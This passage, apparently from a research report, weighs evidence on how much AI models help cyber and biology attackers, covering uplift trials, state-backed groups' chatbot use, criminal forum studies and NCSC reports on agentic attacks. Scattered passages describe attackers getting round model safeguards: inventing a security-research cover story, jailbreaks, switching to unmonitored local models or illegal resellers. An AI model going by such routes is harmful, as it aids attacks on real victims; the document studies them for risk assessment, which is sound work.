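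The width of the range is the share of actors the company missed. If there were 10,000 actors and the company caught 1,810, the range would still be 0% to 81.9%. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes this uncertainty from ordinary statistical error, which shrinks as a sample grows. Uncertainty from gaps in the data shrinks only when researchers collect better data, such as data with fewer missing cases.

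However, more cases of the same kind would strengthen the likelihood ratio, which would rise from 1.5 to about 55 with ten times as many actors. The two results differ because the likelihood ratio, unlike the bounds, assumes that skilled actors who gained a capability are as easy to catch as skilled actors who didn't. If the new capability helps people hide, or if those who gain most have moved to a model that runs on their own computers, that assumption fails and the ratio of 55 is wrong.

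#### Narrowing the range

Researchers often fill gaps by assuming that data are "missing at random", which means that whether a case is missing has nothing to do with its outcome. Assuming that caught actors are representative of all actors is an example, and it would narrow the range of 0% to 81.9% to a single answer, 0%. Manski considers the missing-at-random assumption rarely credible when researchers observe a population instead of running an experiment. Under what he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions that people have less reason to believe.

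An analyst could make an intermediate assumption, that uncaught weak actors resemble caught weak actors, without assuming anything about the uncaught skilled actors. The gains of 99 skilled actors would then be unknown, so at most 9.9% of the population gained a new capability. This upper bound is much lower than 81.9%, but the share among skilled actors alone could still be anywhere from 0% to 99%.

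Combining sources can also narrow the range. Manski gives the example of three doctors whose records put a patient's chance of survival between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If their patients have the same chance of survival, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. If a second AI company caught 60% of the people misusing its model and found that none of them had gained new capabilities, its range would be 0% to 40%. That range would also apply to people misusing the first company's model, but only if people gained new capabilities at the same rate on both services. That assumption is hard to defend when the models and safeguards differ.

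The bounds on the misuse record are even wider than in the example. A survey organisation knows how many people didn't answer, but an AI company doesn't know how many malicious users it missed. If that number could be very large, the upper limit could be close to 100%.

Uplift is even harder to bound, because the record contains no results without AI. Suppose 30% of the caught actors succeeded in their attacks with AI. Without it, anywhere from none to all of them might have succeeded, so the group's average uplift is between −70 and +30 percentage points. Assuming that AI never makes anyone less successful narrows this to between 0 and 30 points. A low success rate among caught actors would therefore mean that their average uplift was small at most, but investigators seldom see whether an attack succeeded.

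#### Making decisions with a wide range

The statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar worst-case approach to surveys in 1954, but later decided that it wasn't useful because it allowed for such large errors. Manski's response to this kind of objection is that researchers should admit when their data don't support a strong conclusion, and that people can still make sensible decisions without one.

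He criticises the usual statistical test in medicine for ignoring how much patients lose if the choice of treatment is wrong. Under that test, the old treatment stays in use unless a trial gives strong enough evidence for the new one. He prefers a rule called minimax regret. The decision-maker works out how far each option could fall short of the best choice in the worst case, then picks the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall.

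For example, suppose a company can pay 100 units for extra monitoring that would prevent all the harm its model adds, and that this harm is either zero or the 945 units from the earlier example. If the company pays and there was no harm to prevent, the shortfall is 100 units. If it doesn't pay and the harm is real, the shortfall is 945 minus the 100 it saved, or 845, so under the rule it should pay. If the monitoring cost 600 units, the shortfall would be 600 for paying needlessly and 345 for not paying when the harm is real, so under the rule it should not pay. The company can apply the rule without first deciding whether the mundane record is accurate about the model.

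### When the inference is sound

A record without novel cases is good evidence that a model gives attackers no new capabilities when four conditions hold:

1. The company catches enough actors at the skill level in question that a novel case would probably have turned up.
2. Actors who gain a new capability are no harder to catch than equally skilled actors who don't.
3. Investigators would recognise a new capability, and the company would publish the case.
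4. The actors tried to get new capabilities from the model, and the conclusion applies only to that model with the safeguards it had at the time.

If uplift doesn't vary with skill, the company doesn't need to catch skilled actors in particular. If uplift is known to fall with skill, the uplift weak actors get is an upper limit for the rest. A claim that AI gives attackers little uplift of any kind, including speed and lower costs, also requires an estimate of what the actors would have done without AI.

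Outsiders have had few ways to check the first condition. Goldstein and Sastry noted in 2024 that no third party had verified whether AI companies would catch particular kinds of misuse.

If the 180 weak actors in the example are typical of weak actors in general, a report with no novel cases makes it unlikely that many weak actors gained a new capability. If more than about 1.7% of them had, the report would have had at least a 95% chance of including a novel case. With only 40 cases, that figure would be about 7%. OpenAI's total of more than 40 disrupted networks by October 2025 included propaganda operations, so the limit for hackers alone would be higher. Even so, a record like this counts against the fear that a model with working safeguards routinely turns beginners into attackers with new abilities.

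The absence of novel cases also limits what we can believe about skilled actors. If the company in the example caught 10% of them and 40% had gained a new capability, the chance of a report with no novel cases would be less than 2%. Anyone who thinks that many skilled actors gained a new capability must also think that the company misses well over 90% of skilled actors, that those who gained one are especially hard to catch, or that investigators are finding novel cases that don't become public.

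## Does AI help weak actors or skilled ones more?

Most observed misuse cases involve weak actors who gained little from AI. What these cases imply about skilled actors depends on which group gains more, and testing that requires experiments with people of different skill levels. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, described an early attempt in *Hacking with AI* (2024). In June 2023, people with varying hacking experience played cyber war games using either ChatGPT or search engines. Larger trials followed in 2025 and 2026.

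### The RAND trial

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to study how much AI helps attackers below expert level. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The challenges made up three attack chains, each covering an operation from start to finish. RAND randomly assigned half of the participants to work with AI and half without it, and compared novices with more technical participants. Those with AI used leading chatbots of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

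On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Both comparisons suggest that AI helps less skilled people more, but the uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant, so they could be due to chance.

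A trial of this size was unlikely to detect such a difference. If the participants formed four equal groups of about 39 (novices and technical participants, with and without AI) and about 30% of them finished the easiest chain, the 13-point gap between the two uplifts would have a 95% confidence interval of about −16 to +42 points. Under the same assumptions, RAND would have needed about 1,560 participants, ten times as many, for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 13 points. The trial therefore does not rule out that technical participants gained more than novices.

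Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI, so measured uplift was close to zero for everybody. A participant who would have got nowhere alone but nearly finished with AI would count the same as one AI didn't help at all, so these results don't help settle whether AI helps weak or skilled actors more.

The speed figures have a different weakness, because they cover only people who finished. Some novices probably finished only because they had AI, and if they were slower than the rest, they lowered the average speed of the AI group. In that case, the true speedup for novices was more than 2.2 times.

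AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think that AI gave people some combination of basic skills and the motivation to continue. Some people who would otherwise give up on misuse early may therefore get as far as a first attempt.

The models also refused at least one request from half of the participants with AI. Of those participants, 40% had to follow up three or more times, which slowed them down. The results therefore describe models with safeguards in place, as most of the misuse record does.

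### Novices and experts in reverse engineering

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer difference in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Its 24 novices averaged about two years' experience and its 24 experts about six. Each participant analysed two programs of similar difficulty, using AI for only one of them, which the researchers chose at random. Participants then explained how each program worked and how to get at a secret stored in it. Two researchers graded the explanations out of 8, and the rate of understanding was the score divided by the time taken.

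With AI, the novices' rate rose by about 98% (p = 0.03) and was no longer statistically distinguishable from the experts', which hardly changed. However, Basque and colleagues tested the two groups separately, and a significant gain in only one group doesn't prove that the gains differ, especially with only 24 people in each group.

Other measurements from the study help explain the pattern. When functions in the programs carried out standard algorithms that anyone can look up, the models named them correctly 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people. On the remaining functions, the models were right 57% of the time and people 65%, a difference that was not significant. AI was therefore best at recognising algorithms that an expert is likely to know already. Some experts did worse with AI because the models reported vulnerabilities that weren't there.

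The participants used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are older than those in the RAND trial. They asked about one function at a time or typed questions into a chat box, so they still directed all the work themselves.

### Penetration testers with an AI agent

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a more recent way of working, in which people use a program that lets an AI model run commands and edit files. They recruited 40 penetration testers, who break into clients' networks, with the clients' permission, to find weaknesses. They paired testers with similar experience and randomly chose one from each pair to use AI. All the testers had eight hours to attack the same practice network. Those with AI used Claude Code with a DeepSeek model.

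The researchers gave each confirmed weakness 1 to 8 points according to its severity. Testers with AI averaged 66 points and those without it averaged 27, and the tester with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. Such a large gain for people who already had relevant skills makes it hard to argue that AI helps only beginners.

Matching the testers by experience makes the comparison fair, but the average gain doesn't show whether more experienced testers gained more or less than the others. The spread of scores gives a hint. The median was 56.5 with AI and 13 without, but the highest score was 135 with AI and 158 without.

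Results inside the network look similar. Thirteen of the 20 testers with AI got past the outer systems to the internal ones, compared with three of the 20 without. But the thirteen got no further than the best testers without AI. They found weaknesses on 7.8 machines on average, compared with 8.0 for the three who got in unaided.

This suggests that the weaker testers gained most, but it isn't proof, because each maximum comes from one person and three people are too few for a reliable average. AI may also have narrowed the testers' choice of route. Of the thirteen testers with AI who got inside, twelve entered through the same application. Two of the testers without AI got in through a gateway that nobody in the AI group managed to exploit.

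### Evidence from hacking contests

In one large cybersecurity contest, however, experienced teams were more productive with AI agents, while less skilled teams did worse. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reported results from 1,078 teams, 120 of which used agents. Hack The Box, which ran the contest, found that 73.3% of the AI teams that attempted a challenge succeeded, compared with 46% of the teams without AI.

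The teams chose whether to use an agent, so the confounding problem from the second section applies here. An experienced team that set up its own agent may be stronger than other experienced teams even without it. A team of beginners may turn to an agent because it is already struggling. Either pattern would make AI appear to help experts more than beginners, even if it helped both equally.

In another live contest, described in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), people who rated themselves highly in both hacking and AI got the best scores. These are results with AI, or Y(s,1) in the earlier notation, and strong hackers might have scored best without it too. Of the people with low hacking expertise but high AI expertise, 64% reached intermediate or high scores. Skill at hacking and skill at using AI are separate, so an actor who looks weak by the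 usual standards may be good at using a model.

### What biology trials add

Biology trials have mostly tested novices, because the main fear is that AI will let untrained people do work that used to require a specialist. The results depend heavily on whether the work is done on a computer or in a laboratory.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It lists a computer-based study of 57 novices, in which those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. Scale Labs, which helped run that study, reported that the novices with AI beat trained experts on several sets of tasks. But the experts worked without AI, so the comparison doesn't show how much AI would have helped them.

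The same overview reports that Claude Opus 4 improved results by a factor of 2.53, and Claude Sonnet 4 by a factor of 1.70, in Anthropic's controlled trial on acquiring biological weapons. An earlier Anthropic trial, with 30 experts and Claude 3, found no significant uplift. The later models may have been better, so the two results don't show whether expertise affects uplift.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied the question in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their funders included the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI companies set up to work on safety. Over eight weeks, 153 novices worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model how someone would build a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the leading models of mid-2025 with the safety classifiers turned off, while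 the rest had only the internet.

Four of the 77 novices with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI may have helped with individual tasks such as cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (P = 0.059). A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.42-fold gain on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. As in the RAND trial, so few people finished that a large effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence.

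The researchers also checked whether AI helped some novices more than others with cell culture, and found no sign that prior biology experience made a difference. But nobody in the trial had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so it did not test how much AI helps trained biologists. Nonverbal reasoning ability predicted success among the novices without AI. The estimate was almost the same among those with AI, though not statistically significant, so there was no sign that AI made up for differences in ability.

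Hong and colleagues suggest that experts might get more from the same models, since they can ask precise questions, recognise a wrong answer and know what to ask next. The novices struggled most with assembling DNA, where the models often gave them incorrect sequences and materials. Trained biologists might have caught those mistakes, but none took part in the trial.

### Why uplift can rise or fall with skill

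AI could help weak actors more simply because it supplies knowledge they lack. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight hacking tasks, and those who had AI-written code got nearly one step further on average. A skilled programmer could have written much of that code and would have had less to gain.

Skilled users can make better use of a model. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, one tester noticed that an attack was taking longer than experience suggested it should and asked the model to investigate. The model found the problem and went on to take full control of an internal machine. When the model responded to another tester that no options were left, the tester insisted that it keep looking and eventually got into the internal network. A third tester accepted a similar answer and stopped.

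Checking findings also matters. All 20 testers with AI used it to help write their reports, and expert reviewers rejected about a quarter of the findings these testers submitted. A false finding in a penetration test wastes some of the client's time, but an attacker who acts on one may lose days or attract attention.

These mechanisms can operate together, and which one dominates may depend on the task. Suppose an attack has two steps, writing code for a well-known technique and then finding a way through an unfamiliar network. A novice succeeds at each step 10% of the time. A skilled actor succeeds at the first step 60% of the time and at the second 80%. A chatbot raises both actors' success rate at the first step to 90% but doesn't help with the second. An autonomous agent also raises the first to 90%, and it can do the second step as well as the skilled actor. If the steps are independent,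 the chance of completing the attack is the product of the two steps' success rates.

| Task and tool | Novice, without and with AI | Novice's uplift | Skilled actor, without and with AI | Skilled actor's uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step only, chatbot | 10% → 90% | 80 points | 60% → 90% | 30 points |
| Whole attack, chatbot | 1% → 9% | 8 points | 48% → 72% | 24 points |
| Whole attack, agent | 1% → 72% | 71 points | 48% → 72% | 24 points |

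The chatbot is equally good in the first two rows, but novices gain more on the single step and skilled actors gain more on the whole attack. The novice can now write the code but still struggles to navigate the network. A trial that uses short exercises could therefore find that AI helps novices more, even if it helps skilled actors more in real operations.

Which group gains more also depends on the measure. In the second row, the chatbot makes the novice nine times as likely to succeed and the skilled actor one and a half times as likely, but the skilled actor gains more in percentage points. Percentage points are the right measure for estimating how many extra attacks succeed. RAND reported them for completion, but Basque and colleagues reported a percentage change, so their 98% isn't directly comparable with RAND's 18 points.

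### When an agent does most of the work

The last row of the table is now plausible. RAND used newer models to retry the challenges from its earlier trial and published the results in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026). Using Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the researchers solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. They gave the agents simple instructions that showed no real knowledge of hacking and intervened only when a process stalled. In the original trial, people with some security background had mostly failed the harder challenges after eight hours with a chatbot.

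On these tasks, the agents needed almost no skill from the user. If a novice could install the program and get the same results, their chance of completing the harder chains would rise from almost none to very good. But RAND's researchers ran the agents themselves, so nobody has shown that novices would do equally well. The practice systems also had no defenders trying to detect and stop the attack.

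Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Humans vs. Machines*, using the two programs from the reverse engineering study. They gave agents a description of each challenge but no advice on how to solve it. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 understood both programs about as well as the ten best human participants. The agents took around 11 minutes per program, while those participants took 75 minutes on one and 47 on the other. When an agent can match the best human analysts without help, a novice who passes on its answer may look like an expert.

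The six other models that Doria and colleagues tested did less well, and preparing the code for them made a difference. Gemma 4 31B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics processor, scored 3.2 out of 7 on one program when it had to look up the code piece by piece, and 6.8 when it was given the whole program in a readable form. The same change made no significant difference to the leading commercial models as a group. A skilled user may therefore still have a considerable advantage with a small model, such as one that an attacker runs privately to avoid monitoring. Anthropic expects that actors will increasingly be set apart by the software they build around a model so that it can chain the stages of an attack together.

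Models have improved quickly since the RAND trial. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI measures the length of hacking tasks that models can complete alone by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length models could manage with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would have more than tripled between August 2025, when the newest models in RAND's trial were current, and April 2026, the date of the models in the retest. AISI also found that recent models that anyone can download perform about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

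Yu and colleagues' trial shows that people can still contribute when an agent does most of the work. When the same agent attacked the network alone, it scored 76 points, more than the average tester using it. But it never reached an internal machine, because it kept working on one application without success. A tester who was stuck on the same application told the agent to try a different one and got inside. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and a more capable model might have changed course unaided.

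### Estimates for attackers whom no trial covers

Researchers have to estimate how much AI helps ransomware gangs and state intelligence services because they can't recruit them for trials. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) attempted this in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a project led by the research organisation SaferAI. They modelled nine kinds of attack by actors ranging from amateurs to well-resourced groups. For each kind, they estimated the number of attackers, how often they would attack, their chance of success and the damage they would do. They began with figures for attackers who used little or no AI, then estimated how each figure would change as AI got better at two standard sets of hacking tasks.

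In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of the time increased the total expected damage. AI helped low-level attackers more in some scenarios and high-level attackers more in others, as one would expect if the effect of skill depends on the task.

These results are informed guesses about uplift and much weaker evidence than a trial. Nine security experts made estimates for one scenario. For the rest, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked for implausible values. Where the researchers could compare the two groups, the simulated experts tended to predict smaller increases than the human experts did in quantities such as the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

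### Which way the evidence leans

With the chatbots of 2024 and 2025, novices probably gained more than skilled people on short, well-documented tasks. The reverse engineering study is the best evidence for this, and the RAND trial points the same way but was too small to confirm it. Most recorded misuse involves tasks of this kind, such as phishing emails, translation and small coding fixes. If weak actors gained little from AI on these tasks, skilled actors probably didn't gain much more.

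That reasoning doesn't apply to long operations. Novices with chatbots seldom completed the harder tasks in the RAND and laboratory trials, and neither trial included people who could usually complete them unaided, so the results are compatible with a large gain for experts. Yu and colleagues found a large gain for penetration testers on a long, open-ended task, but they used a newer model and an agent instead of a chatbot. Nobody has compared the uplift for novices and experienced attackers using the same AI on the same realistic operation.

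Agents have probably increased uplift most for novices, since RAND's retest suggests that novices can now attempt attacks that even technical users could not complete in 2025. The older mundane cases are therefore a poor guide to what weak actors can do today, and they are no better a guide to skilled actors, who can use the same agents and may know when to overrule them.

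## How strong is the case that the mundane record reflects real limits?

The simplest explanation of the mundane record is that attackers gained little from AI because the models weren't capable enough to help them much. The companies caught some of the world's best-resourced hacking groups as well as weak actors, and researchers who used no company data also found little disruption. The case is strong for ordinary criminals who used chatbots up to the middle of 2026. It is much weaker for state-backed groups, which can keep sensitive work away from a monitored service, and for agents that use familiar methods at much greater speed.

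### State-backed groups were in the record from the start

Between February 2024 and February 2026, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google named at least fourteen groups that they linked to governments. The first five in the table come from the companion posts by Microsoft and OpenAI, and the next three from later OpenAI reports. The last six appear in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which covers the final months of 2025.

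| Reported | Group | Country | Main uses of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Forest Blizzard | Russia | Research on satellite communications and radar, scripting |
| February 2024 | Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Finding defence experts, phishing text, basic scripting |
| February 2024 | Crimson Sandstorm | Iran | App and web development, phishing text |
| February 2024 | Charcoal Typhoon | China | Research on companies and security tools, debugging |
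| February 2024 | Salmon Typhoon | China | Translating technical papers, coding help |
| October 2024 | CyberAv3ngers | Iran | Research on industrial control equipment |
| June 2025 | Vixen Panda, Keyhole Panda | China | Open-source research, system administration, software development |
| February 2026 | APT42 | Iran | Finding email addresses, inventing personas, translation, debugging |
| February 2026 | UNC2970 | North Korea | Profiling defence and security companies and their staff |
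| February 2026 | Temp.HEX | China | Collecting details on individuals and separatist organisations |
| February 2026 | APT31 | China | Analysing weaknesses in American targets |
| February 2026 | UNC795 | China | Fixing code, research, building a tool to audit code |
| February 2026 | APT41 (likely) | China | Explaining open-source tools, fixing and translating code |

Several of these groups are highly capable. Forest Blizzard, also known as Fancy Bear, is part of Russian military intelligence. Yet most used AI much as an office worker or programmer would. UNC2970, whose members pose as recruiters, looked up job roles and salaries at defence and security companies. APT42 gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona likely to get a reply.

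Google could also compare some conversations with what the users did next. UNC6418, which Google hasn't linked to any country, used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials. Soon afterwards it targeted the same accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. Google therefore had evidence beyond chat logs, and still saw no breakthrough.

However, a skilled group may send only its routine work to a service it knows is monitored. Government hackers have good reason not to paste an unreleased exploit into an American company's chatbot, because the company could warn the victims. They can translate a document there and do the sensitive work on a model running on their own computers. Temp.HEX, for example, used other AI tools besides Gemini. Google also wrote that it relied on the groups' "operational security failures" to disrupt these campaigns, and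 a group that makes fewer such mistakes is harder to catch.

Some groups did ask for more than routine help. APT31 invented a cover story about security research and asked Gemini to analyse test results from specific American targets. UNC795, which used Gemini several days a week, asked for capabilities that Google's policies forbid, and Gemini refused. These requests count against the idea that skilled groups always hold back. But because Gemini refused UNC795's requests, they don't show what the group could have done with the same model without safeguards.

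The earlier calculation with two invented worlds depends heavily on whether companies would notice a new capability. In the skilled-gain world, AI gives 40% of skilled actors a new capability. If all fourteen groups were skilled and the companies would have noticed any new capability, the chance of finding none would be 0.6^14, and the record would favour the no-gain world by about 1,300 to 1. If a group with a new capability revealed it to a company only a quarter of the time, each group would have a 10% chance of appearing as a novel case, and the ratio would fall to about 4 to 1. Both figures treat the groups as independent and ignore the improvement in models over the two years. The companies can't observe how much a group holds back, so nobody knows which ratio is closer to the truth.

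### What cybercriminals tell each other about AI

Evidence from outside the companies avoids this problem. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, March 2026) examined discussions of AI among cybercriminals. The researchers, who work at British universities, later added data up to July.

The researchers used CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They searched it for thirteen terms, including "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (having a model write software from plain-language requests with little thought about the code). After removing threads that began before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, they had 97,895 threads, the latest from 10 December 2025.

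The researchers first ran a program that groups similar texts. It produced 122 topics, 11 of them about AI, and those 11 never had more than 100 threads a month. That count is too low, because the program assigned no topic to 43.7% of the threads on a set of boards devoted to AI.

Two people then closely analysed 3,203 threads: 300 chosen at random, 300 from across the topics, and 2,603 that a language model had flagged as relevant to AI coding. One of the two also read more than 20,000 further discussions. The flagged threads were longer and more detailed than the others, but alone they would have been "wholly misleading", because they made AI coding look much more common than it was. A company could make the same mistake if its monitoring searched for only certain kinds of request.

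Hughes and colleagues found little sign that AI had made it easier for beginners to get into cybercrime. Forum members were fascinated by "dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as having no safeguards, but they mostly asked for free access or speculated about the future. The researchers found no significant evidence of beginners succeeding with these products. The apparent developers of one much-publicised chatbot admitted that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT.

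Those who did benefit from AI usually knew how to program already. They used ordinary chatbots in place of web searches and cheat sheets, mostly for generic code, and checking the results took up some of the time they saved. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using a model to find a new software flaw.

This seems to conflict with the trials in which novices gained more than skilled people. The likely reason for the difference is that beginners on a forum can download a ready-made script for a common attack without AI, whereas trial participants face an unfamiliar challenge. In the earlier notation, Y(s,0) is already high for the crimes that such scripts cover, so even a good model adds little.

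AI helped more with repetitive work that required little hacking skill. Forum members used it to fill spam websites with text, run social media bots and keep up conversations in romance scams. Even in this work, many complained of falling returns as the market became saturated.

For the update, the researchers collected threads up to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290, and read a sample of 575. From January, large numbers of forum members started using Claude for coding, much as legitimate programmers did. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results, and many people finished projects with AI but failed to make money from them.

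#### What silence on a forum means

These findings agree with the companies' verdicts, and they come from people with a motive to boast, since anyone with a reliable new method could have sold it or gained status by explaining it. Hughes and colleagues argue that real gains would therefore have left more traces, such as guides or a market for specialised tools. This argument is persuasive for methods that criminals can profitably sell, but less so for methods that stop working once many people know them. The researchers also acknowledge that the most effective users may have reasons to keep quiet.

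Discussion of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined, which the researchers interpret as a sign of success. The methods may have begun to work, so fewer people needed advice. Practical discussion of AI hacking methods never surged in the same way, which supports the researchers' view that few people had found good ones. But that inference holds only if the people who develop such methods discuss them on open forums.

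The most skilled actors may well not appear in the study's forum data. The study excludes state-backed groups and serious organised crime by design, and it has no data from invitation-only groups. It is good evidence that AI did little for the forum members, but it can't show how much the same models helped a military unit or a large ransomware gang. It also ends before the models of late 2026 and the rise in AI-assisted attacks that British officials reported that autumn.

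Safeguards on the leading models may explain some of the low uplift that the researchers observed. After late 2024, forum members complained that jailbreaks, tricks for getting around a model's refusals, usually stopped working within days or a week. Many turned to open models they could run themselves, but these were slower and less useful. As open models improve, safeguards on the leading models will hold attackers back less.

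### Was writing ever the hard part of phishing?

ChatGPT can write a fluent phishing email in seconds. If difficulty writing such emails had been limiting criminals, phishing should have risen sharply after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, found no such rise. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded no notable increase in reported phishing from 2022 to 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group recorded a gradual rise until March 2023, then a sudden drop, then fairly stable numbers.

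The group attributed the drop in phishing attacks to the end of Freenom, a programme that gave away domain names, which phishers often need for fake login pages. Attacks fell even though a chatbot could still write the emails, so Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who worked at Cisco, infer that writing was probably not the bottleneck.

A formula from computing, known as Amdahl's law, shows why this matters. If AI makes a share f of the work k times faster and doesn't change the rest, then:

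overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Suppose writing takes 5% of the work in a phishing campaign. Even if AI made the writing instantaneous, the whole campaign would be only about 5% faster (1/0.95 ≈ 1.05), so the uplift would be tiny however well the model wrote.

If an agent could also find victims, set up websites and handle replies, it might do 90% of the work ten times faster. By the same formula, the whole campaign would be about 5.3 times faster. The bottleneck argument explains why a chatbot added little to phishing, but it doesn't imply that an agent will also add little.

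A fraudster may not want better writing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda mention Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers send implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. A group like APT42 wants a reply from one particular person, so it needs its emails to be plausible. Better emails could matter a great deal to that person but hardly change the national total.

The crime figures also fail Holland's condition for a before-and-after comparison, because the loss of free domains came within months of ChatGPT's release. Phishing might have fallen further without ChatGPT. AI could also have made each attack more successful without increasing the number of attacks. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest that criminals may have been slow to adopt the tools, which would fit Bengio and colleagues' later judgement that AI had very likely contributed to a rise in phishing.

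Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested leading models on 100 technical prompts that an attacker might realistically send to a chatbot. The models usually complied but were only moderately accurate. This is some of the most direct evidence for the face-value reading, because wrong answers reflect the limits of a model's ability, whereas refusals would have reflected only its safeguards. The evidence applies to early-2025 chatbots answering questions, not to later agents that can test an answer and try again.

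### A marked rise in familiar attacks

In autumn 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, had to assess attacks by such agents. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were already issuing patches at record rates in September, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts still had not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

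Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency may have been measuring something slightly different from exploitation as a whole, but the dates suggest that even a national agency can take weeks to notice a real increase.

The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs for authorised security testing that let a model search for weaknesses and try to exploit them. They ran them on cheap open models or on models they accessed through illegal resellers. The NCSC drew on incidents that organisations had reported, so its evidence didn't depend on an AI company catching a user.

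Even so, its conclusion resembled those of 2024 and 2025. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the officials as writing that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". They added that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, but in the same post they credited the tools with "an uplift in capability". The frameworks were faster and cheaper than people working without them, searched more thoroughly and learned from failures immediately.

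The two statements are compatible if "capability" means the kinds of attack an attacker can carry out in one and the number of attacks in the other. An attacker who can now carry out many more attacks of the same kinds has gained capability only in the second sense. The NCSC makes a similar distinction in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, where it judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

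*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports a case that shows how much this distinction can hide. Eric Loui of the security firm CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker chose the target and asked a model to find a way in, but didn't tell it how to do the research or what to try. The agent found and exploited a well-known type of flaw within 90 minutes.

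This case is mundane in the sense that it involved nothing new, even if the attacker could never have broken in alone. The simple instructions don't show whether the attacker needed the help, because an expert with a good agent has no need to write detailed ones.

The verdict on these attacks also doesn't show what the best models could do. Loui said that many attackers were using older models with safeguards that are easy to overcome. The agency's November post on familiar weaknesses described what attackers were doing. Only a week later, on 1 December, it published the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which responded to what new models could do. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had just solved the hardest hacking test that the AI Security Institute had built.

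### Familiar methods can still bring high uplift

A hypothetical intruder has 40 hours a week and needs 20 hours to attack one company, with a 10% chance of success. That allows two attempts and an average of 0.2 break-ins a week. With an agent, each attempt takes only one hour of the intruder's time, but the chance of success falls to 5% because the agent makes more mistakes. The intruder can now make 40 attempts a week and break into an average of two companies, ten times as many as before, without using any new techniques.

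This exposes a gap in the limit on uplift from the second section. In that section, a verdict of "nothing beyond public techniques" meant that the actor did no better than someone making full use of public tools. That may be true of the kind of attack but not of how many attacks the actor carried out. An intruder with an agent can stick to public techniques and still break into more companies than the best human could in the same time, so a verdict about technique alone sets no upper limit on uplift.

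Lower costs can also change who gets attacked. Suppose breaking into a small firm earns £500 and works one time in twenty, so each attempt is worth £25 on average. An intruder whose time costs £400 per attempt will leave small firms alone. If an agent brings the cost down to £5, attacking them becomes profitable. In a related warning in November, Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said attackers could now exploit long-tolerated weaknesses at a scale "that was once unimaginable".

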